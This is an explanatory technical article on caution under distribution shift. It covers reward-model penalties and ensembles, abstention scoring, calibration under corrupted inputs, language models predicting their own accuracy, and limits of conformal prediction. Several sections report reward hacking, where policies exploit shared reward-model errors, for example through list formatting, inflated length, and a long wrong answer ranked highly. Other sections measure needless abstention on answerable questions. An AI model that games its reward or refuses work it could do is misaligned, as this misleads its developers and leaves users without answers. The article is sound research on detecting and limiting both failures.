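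Across seven design tasks, the conservative method had an average normalized score of 0.985. Gradient ascent averaged 0.750 on a single ordinary network, 0.852 on the mean of several networks' predictions, and 0.829 on the lowest of their predictions. When the task was to design the body of a four-legged robot, gradient ascent on the single network reached 0.293, although the best design in the records already scored 0.565. Pessimism did not help on a DNA-binding task, where the ordinary network scored 0.977 and the conservative one 0.945, a difference within the variation between trials.

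These scores are for the best of 128 proposed designs. For a laboratory that could afford to build only one, a typical proposal's score would matter more.

### Penalizing unusual responses from language models

Many developers train a language model to produce responses that a reward model scores highly. Others use best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Either method may exploit the reward model's errors, which is known as reward hacking.

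Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a penalty for unusual responses. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features, using typical responses to school mathematics problems. The small network predicts poorly on responses unlike those, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity, and each response's final score is

reward − λ × prediction error.

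They tested this with the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model for N up to 512. Each cell in the table gives the highest accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

| Problems | Reward model only | Reward minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
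| Other reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on school mathematics. On the other two sets, choosing the most typical response and ignoring the reward model worked best, so these results reflect a poor reward model as much as the effect of the penalty. Part of the gain may also come from format. In one example, the reward model gave a very high rank to a long, wrong response that lacked the required final line, and the penalty moved it to 996th place out of 1,000.

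A more accurate predictor was less useful. A larger predictor roughly halved the prediction error on typical responses, but accuracy at N = 512 was 80.2%, compared with 82.2% for a simpler one. Yu and colleagues say this happened because the larger predictor also became good at predicting the features of unusual responses.

The standard safeguard in reinforcement learning is a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from the initial language model. It subtracts

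β × ln(new probability of the response / original probability).

If training makes a response 100 times more likely, the penalty is 4.6β, whether the reward model has learned from thousands of similar responses or none. The penalty can therefore block real improvements and still allow errors. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that one example of a poor response can badly mislead many preference-training methods, even when the data cover good responses well. It also proves that staying close to the initial model does not prevent this.

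A penalty can instead depend on the reward model's internal features. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalizes a response according to how far its features lie outside the usual spread for the initial model's responses. It derives this penalty by taking the worst case over reward functions consistent with the data. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) is closer to the method for designs. It alternates between selecting responses that the current reward model rates highly and retraining the reward model to be pessimistic. The policy can then train without a KL penalty.

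### Ensembles of reward models

A developer can also train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a warning. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance. The table applies them to invented scores from five models, with λ = 0.5.

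| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Bad, overrated by four models | 3, 3, 3, 3, −2 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Bad, overrated by all five | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Both pessimistic rules prefer the good response to the one that only four models overrate. No rule catches the error that all five share.

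Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are versions of one formula,

−β ln(average of e^(−score/β)).

This approaches the mean as β grows and the lowest score as β approaches zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. For other distributions, this variance rule can subtract too much. With β = 0.1, the rule gives the second response a score of 2 − 5 × 4 = −18, though no model scored it below −2. The full formula gives −1.8. The variance is also hard to estimate from a small ensemble. With five models, the typical relative error is about 71%.

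Coste and colleagues tested the rules using a large reward model in place of human judgment. They trained ensembles of five small reward models on its preferences, sometimes after flipping 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-N sampling, the ensembles improved the final result by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, and the two pessimistic rules showed no reward hacking. In reinforcement learning, these rules also needed a KL penalty to prevent reward hacking, but a weight of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

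Results with human preference data were less encouraging. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models that differed in the random seed for pretraining or only in the seed for fine-tuning. They used single models and ensembles to choose among summaries, then measured how often a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to an ordinary one. It did so 85.3% of the time for a single model, 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for an ensemble with separate pretraining. Averaging the ensemble's scores usually worked as well as combining them in more pessimistic ways.

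Reward models still shared errors when they were pretrained separately. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against an ensemble of these models, the proportion of answers in list form rose to roughly 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries became twice as long when the reward was for quality, and shorter and less specific when it was for factual accuracy. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalize.

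Afrin and Shihab proved that a shared error cannot be detected from the scores alone. Suppose every reward model adds 2 points to any answer in list form. The scores would be identical if lists really were 2 points better, so telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence of quality.

They also estimated how much independent information an ensemble contains. If the errors of J models have an average correlation of ρ, the ensemble is equivalent to J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models. Their ensembles of four were equivalent to about 1.5 independent models, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1.8. An ensemble equivalent to 1.5 independent models reduces the typical overstatement under search by only 18%, compared with 50% for four independent models.

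In another test, Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. The chosen answer was right for 10.0% of the problems when they rated answers by the mean of the five scores and 10.8% when they used the lowest score, a difference well within chance. The small language model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so the test could easily have missed modest differences.

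*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that, in the favorable case where the reward models are unbiased, the policy's shortfall in true reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of models n grows. A developer should therefore put more effort into making the models different than into choosing how to combine them. *RewardUQ* (2026) found that no single way of measuring a reward model's uncertainty was best in every case.

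### What pessimism costs

Pessimism reduces overestimation by accepting more underestimation, according to *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020), so a pessimistic system misses some options that are better than the familiar ones. Researchers are still trying to reduce these misses. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) train the value function on several recorded steps at a time, which keeps its estimates closer to the value of the recorded behavior. They report that this reduces excessive pessimism and significantly outperforms single-step methods.

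A system that avoids unfamiliar options never learns about them. Suppose a familiar treatment has a known value of 1.0, and a new one has an estimated value of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting one standard deviation gives the new treatment a score of 0.5, so the system never tries it and never becomes more certain of its value. Adding one standard deviation gives 2.5, so the system would try it. Yu and colleagues took their penalty from curiosity methods, which reward the same prediction error to encourage exploration. A hospital could use the pessimistic score in routine care and the optimistic one to decide which treatments to test in a controlled trial.

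The right amount of pessimism is hard to choose without measuring true quality. On school mathematics, Yu and colleagues varied the weight of the penalty from 0 (reward only) to 1 (penalty only). Accuracy at N = 512 was 71.2% at 0, 72.5% at 0.2, 81.0% at 0.8 and 79.8% at 1. On the other two problem sets, the penalty alone worked best. They could identify the best weight because they knew the right answers.

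Some methods offer a default level of pessimism. Trabucco and colleagues limit how far the average prediction for designs found by the search can exceed the average for recorded designs. On a normalized scale, a limit of 0.5 worked for all their continuous tasks and 2.0 for all their discrete ones. Hahami and colleagues suggest setting λ to 1/(2β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty, but this assumes that the ensemble's variance matches its real uncertainty.

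A guarantee for a particular reward model takes far more data. Afrin and Shihab derived a limit on overstatement that a developer can calculate from pairs of responses with known quality. With 80 pairs, the limit was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs.

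## Testing whether the caution holds

The developers of the lesion classifier can choose a loss that makes referral the default, train on well-chosen stand-ins, and still end up with a model that sends home the patient with the unknown condition. To find out, they have to test it on inputs unlike its training data. But once they have used a shift to set a threshold, or even to choose between two losses, they can no longer infer much about other shifts from good results on that one.

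### A test that gets harder by degrees

1. Before training, set aside several kinds of shift. For the lesion classifier, these could be blurred photographs, photographs with part of the lesion out of frame, photographs from another hospital, and a few conditions that the developers remove from the training set.
2. Keep all of them out of training, temperature fitting, and the choice of loss, stand-ins and threshold.
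3. Increase each shift by degrees, from barely noticeable to severe.
4. At each degree, plot three numbers on one chart: accuracy when the model has to answer everything, average confidence, and the share of cases on which it abstains.

If the caution holds, the model's confidence falls along with its accuracy as inputs become less familiar, and it abstains more often. If only accuracy falls, the model is becoming overconfident. If abstention rises while accuracy stays level, the model is refusing inputs it could handle.

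A photograph from a new camera and one with the lesion partly out of frame test different things. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) distinguishes shifts that preserve the link between input and answer from shifts that remove evidence about the answer. A better model might handle the new camera, but it can't recover the part of the lesion outside the frame.

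Unlike blur, the removed conditions have no natural scale, but the developers can rank them by how easily a simple classifier distinguishes their photographs from the training photographs. Kang and colleagues measured unfamiliarity this way.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image models, half of them pretrained on satellite or aerial pictures. They trained a simple classifier on top of each model, then added synthetic clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity. The table shows average accuracy.

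| Corruption | None | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clouds | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 84% | 15% | 8% |
| Motion blur | 84% | 66% | 47% |

As severity rose, confidence fell much more slowly than accuracy, so almost every model became more overconfident. Under the heaviest clouds, calibration errors ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. Clouds cover the whole picture at that level, so low accuracy is expected, but the models should have been less confident. Abstaining on the least confident 10% of answers improved accuracy on the rest when the images were clean, but this gain disappeared as severity rose.

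### What each measure shows and hides

Suppose three models each get 70 of 100 answers right. The "flat" model reports 70% confidence on every answer. The "sorted" model reports 90% confidence on 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 40% confidence on the other 40 answers, of which 16 are right. The "inflated" model gives the same answers as the sorted model but reports 99% instead of 90%, and 90% instead of 40%.

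| Measure | Flat | Sorted | Inflated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error (lower is better) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Chance that a right answer outranks a wrong one | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Error rate among the 60 most confident answers | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Points per question at L = 4, answering above 80% confidence | 0 | 0.30 | −0.50 |

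The flat model gets a perfect score on expected calibration error, although its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to withhold. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) warn about this trivial solution. For the same reason, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) uses the Brier score and log loss as its main measures and calibration error only as a secondary check.

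Calibration error also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. For some of the newer, underconfident image models that Hekler and colleagues tested, it fell as the images were corrupted more heavily, even though accuracy fell too. The corruption raised the models' confidence relative to their accuracy, which partly cancelled their original underconfidence. A developer can see this drift towards overconfidence by plotting average confidence minus accuracy and keeping the sign.

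The Brier score responds to both poor calibration and poor separation, but it also depends on how hard the questions are. A calibrated model that reports 90% confidence has an expected score of 0.09, and one that reports 50% has 0.25. The score is therefore better for comparing two models at the same degree of shift than for following one model as the shift grows.

Ranking measures don't distinguish the sorted model from the inflated one, because the size of the reported numbers doesn't affect them. They can also be misleading when nearly every answer is wrong. Lehmann and colleagues saw one such measure appear to recover under severe sensor noise because so few right answers were left to separate from the wrong ones.

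A curve of error rate against the share of questions answered shows how much a hospital could lower its error rate by referring more patients. But the curve lets the hospital choose the confidence cut-off after seeing the results. Although the model with inflated confidence looks good on this curve, it answers every question and gets 30% wrong when the cut-off is fixed at 80% in advance.

Outlier detection measures whether a score separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. It doesn't require diagnoses, so it is useful when none of the model's answers apply. However, a classifier scores better for flagging an ordinary mole photographed with a new camera, even if it would have diagnosed the mole correctly, and gains nothing for referring a familiar mole it would have misdiagnosed.

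### Scoring at several penalties

The points in the last row of the table come closest to measuring what the hospital cares about, but they depend on the penalty L. A developer who is unsure of L can calculate the score for several values.

Suppose model A answers everything and gets 60% right and 40% wrong. Model B is the same model with a rule for abstaining, and it gets 50% right, gets 10% wrong and abstains on 40%. Their average scores are

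A: 0.6 − 0.4L

B: 0.5 − 0.1L

A leads only while L is below 1/3, which corresponds to an answering threshold of 25%.

| System | L = 0 | L = 1/3 | L = 1 | L = 4 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.20 | −1.00 | −3.00 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.40 |
| Model A, withholding 40% of answers at random | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.12 | −0.60 | −1.80 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

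Always abstaining beats B once L is above 5, so a developer who compared only A with B at L = 9 would pick a system that is worse than having no system. The random row, a second useful baseline, beats A by 0.4 points at L = 4, although it abstains without regard to which answers are wrong. Scoring higher than a model that always answers is therefore no evidence that a model abstains on the right questions.

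Of the 40 answers that B withholds, 10 would have been right and 30 wrong, so B needlessly refuses a sixth of the questions it could have answered correctly. To count such refusals, the developer has to rerun the test with abstention switched off. It also helps to include easy questions, such as ones the model gets right in ten attempts out of ten, because almost any abstention on those is needless.

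Averaging scores over penalties can hide how rarely a system answers. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, the original model, filtered by its own calibrated confidence, scored slightly above zero on TriviaQA when averaged over two thresholds, but at the stricter threshold of 0.85 it answered only two of the 2,000 questions. Better confidence estimates may still not be good enough to use. On NQ-Open in the same study, the trained selector scored below always abstaining, even though it ranked a right answer above a wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 65% for the original model's confidence, and had a better Brier score.

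The grading also needs checking, because a grader that marks right answers wrong will make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. The researchers reviewed a sample of answers, including 62 that the automatic grader had marked wrong, and judged 40 of those 62 to be right. They chose the sample to cover different kinds of decision, so it doesn't give the grader's overall error rate.

### Whether good results carry over

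In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues showed that accuracy and calibration both got worse as inputs shifted further from the training data, whichever method they used. They applied 16 kinds of distortion at five intensities to photographs, and also tested text models and models that predict clicks on advertisements. Better calibration on ordinary test data usually didn't mean better calibration on shifted data. Ensembles performed best under shift on most of the tasks.

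Lehmann and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 models for satellite images by calibration error on clean images and again under clouds of severity 3. The rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, so picking the best-calibrated model on clean images would have been little better than picking at random. The rankings at severities 3 and 5 had a correlation of 0.72, so calibration under a moderate shift does help predict calibration under a severe shift of the same kind. It may not predict calibration under a different kind of shift, because the best-calibrated model under clouds was only average under motion blur.

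Robustness can also disappear when a developer adapts a model to a new task. The newer image models that Hekler and colleagues tested stayed fairly well calibrated on corrupted everyday photographs. After the models were fine-tuned on skin images, their calibration error again rose with their error rate. Hekler and colleagues conclude that the robustness came from extensive pretraining on similar pictures rather than from the architecture. Language models trained with RLCR showed a similar gap between their training task and other datasets.

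### What models learn when they predict their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, offer an explanation for such gaps. They trained ten fairly small open language models to predict their own accuracy, then examined what the predictions followed. The models answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, so the researchers could read the probability of each option directly. They compared two quantities:

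accuracy = the probability given to the right option

consistency = 1 − (entropy of the probabilities) / ln M,

where M is the number of options. Consistency is 1 if a single option gets all the probability and 0 if every option gets the same. Suppose a model gives option A 97% and the other three options 1% each. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option is right, but its accuracy is 97% if A is right and 1% if B is right.

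The researchers added an extra output to a copy of each model and trained the copy, with a squared-error loss, to predict the original's accuracy before seeing an answer. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. The researchers held whole topics out of training, so they tested a model trained on anatomy and surgery with questions on ophthalmology, physiology and dermatology.

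Before training, the confidence the models stated in words had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation on the new topics was 0.73. That result alone is not enough to call the training a success. The table shows what the confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, tracked.

| Test questions | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
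| New medical topics | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| New type of arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The new type of arithmetic was multiplication by a one-digit number. Training had included harder multiplications and equally easy additions, so the test questions were much closer to the training questions than in medicine. When models trained on arithmetic took the academic and medical tests, their confidence also followed consistency. Yax and colleagues measured how far each of 38,581 test questions was from the nearest training questions. Confidence was closer to accuracy on nearby questions and closer to consistency on distant ones, with a correlation of 0.49 between distance and this difference.

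The models learned to follow consistency early in training and accuracy later. On the academic and medical questions, they followed accuracy only for the questions they had trained on.

Consistency is a reasonable guide when a model spreads its probability over several guesses, but it can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. On the new medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B was highly confident both on questions it nearly always got right and on many it nearly always got wrong. Its confidence never fell below 25%, the score of a blind guess, although its accuracy was often close to zero. Yax and colleagues point out that a model can learn a false claim from its training text as firmly as a true one, and both may then produce the same internal signal.

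Asking the model the same question more times doesn't help. In the example with 97% on option A, about 48 of 50 sampled answers would be A, whether or not A was correct.

Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect such errors from the inside. Near the training data, the models did learn which kinds of question they get wrong, but this required labeled answers and didn't generalize far. When the researchers read the prediction from the middle of the network rather than the end, confidence mostly followed consistency even close to the training data. The tendency to follow consistency is therefore the firmer of the two findings. The study covers only small models and quick answers, and step-by-step reasoning might expose some consistent errors.

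A caution test should report consistent errors separately. The developer can ask each question ten times, collect the questions on which the model gives the same wrong answer at least nine times, and count how many of those answers have confidence above the threshold.

### Why adjustments tuned on familiar data lose their guarantees

In temperature scaling, the right temperature depends on how accurate the model is. The lesion classifier with log-odds of 10 needed a temperature of 3.4 on familiar photographs. If only 60% of its answers are right at another hospital, it needs a temperature of about 25 there, which can't be determined from the familiar photographs.

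Lehmann and colleagues fitted the temperature on 400 clean images. Under clouds of severity 3, scaling changed the average calibration error of the models pretrained on satellite and aerial images only from 0.400 to 0.403. Ovadia and colleagues found that scaling lowered the median calibration error from 0.127 to 0.049 on distorted CIFAR-10 images but raised it from 0.097 to 0.113 on shifted advertising data. Scaling can be especially harmful when a model is underconfident on familiar inputs, because it then raises confidence on unfamiliar inputs too. It increased the calibration error of EVA, one of the newer models that Hekler and colleagues tested, by 0.034 on the most heavily corrupted images.

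*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* explains that reweighting the familiar cases to resemble the new population requires that a given input have the same chance of each label in both populations, and that the familiar cases include every kind of input found in the new population. If a condition is missing from the familiar cases, the second requirement isn't met, because there are no photographs of it to reweight.

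Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a list of answers, and guarantees how often the list contains the right one. A hospital that wants 90% could proceed as follows:

1. For each of 99 photographs with known diagnoses, record 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the right diagnosis.
2. Take the 90th smallest of these numbers as the cut-off.
3. For a new photograph, list every diagnosis whose number is at or below the cut-off. A list with both "benign" and "malignant" on it means a referral.

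If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the number for the true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This argument works for any classifier, however bad, but it fails if the new patient comes from a different population. Suppose the patient has an unknown malignant condition that the classifier always rates as 99.9% likely to be benign. The number for the true diagnosis is then always 0.999. It could be the highest of the 100 every time, in which case the list would never include "malignant".

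The guarantee is also an average over patients. If 95% of lesions are benign, the lists can contain the right diagnosis for 90% of lesions overall but only 14% of malignant ones, as long as they contain it for 94% of benign ones.

Even a change in how a developer runs the model can break the guarantee. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the questions and the eight language models the same and changed only the numerical precision and the temperature applied to the model's probabilities. With a target of 90%, the lists contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when the settings matched those used to find the cut-off. When the settings differed, the average was 63.9% and the worst case was 50.8%. A developer can restore the guarantee for a known group of settings by finding a cut-off for each one and using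 the most cautious, but cannot do this for conditions that are not yet known.

Some systems apply the method to longer texts by deleting every claim whose score is below a cut-off. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that the guarantee did not hold under shifts in the data or with misleading extra material. They also point out that the usual measure counts an empty text as factual, so a system can meet a strict target by deleting everything. For this reason, they also report how often any text is left and whether it is enough to answer the question.
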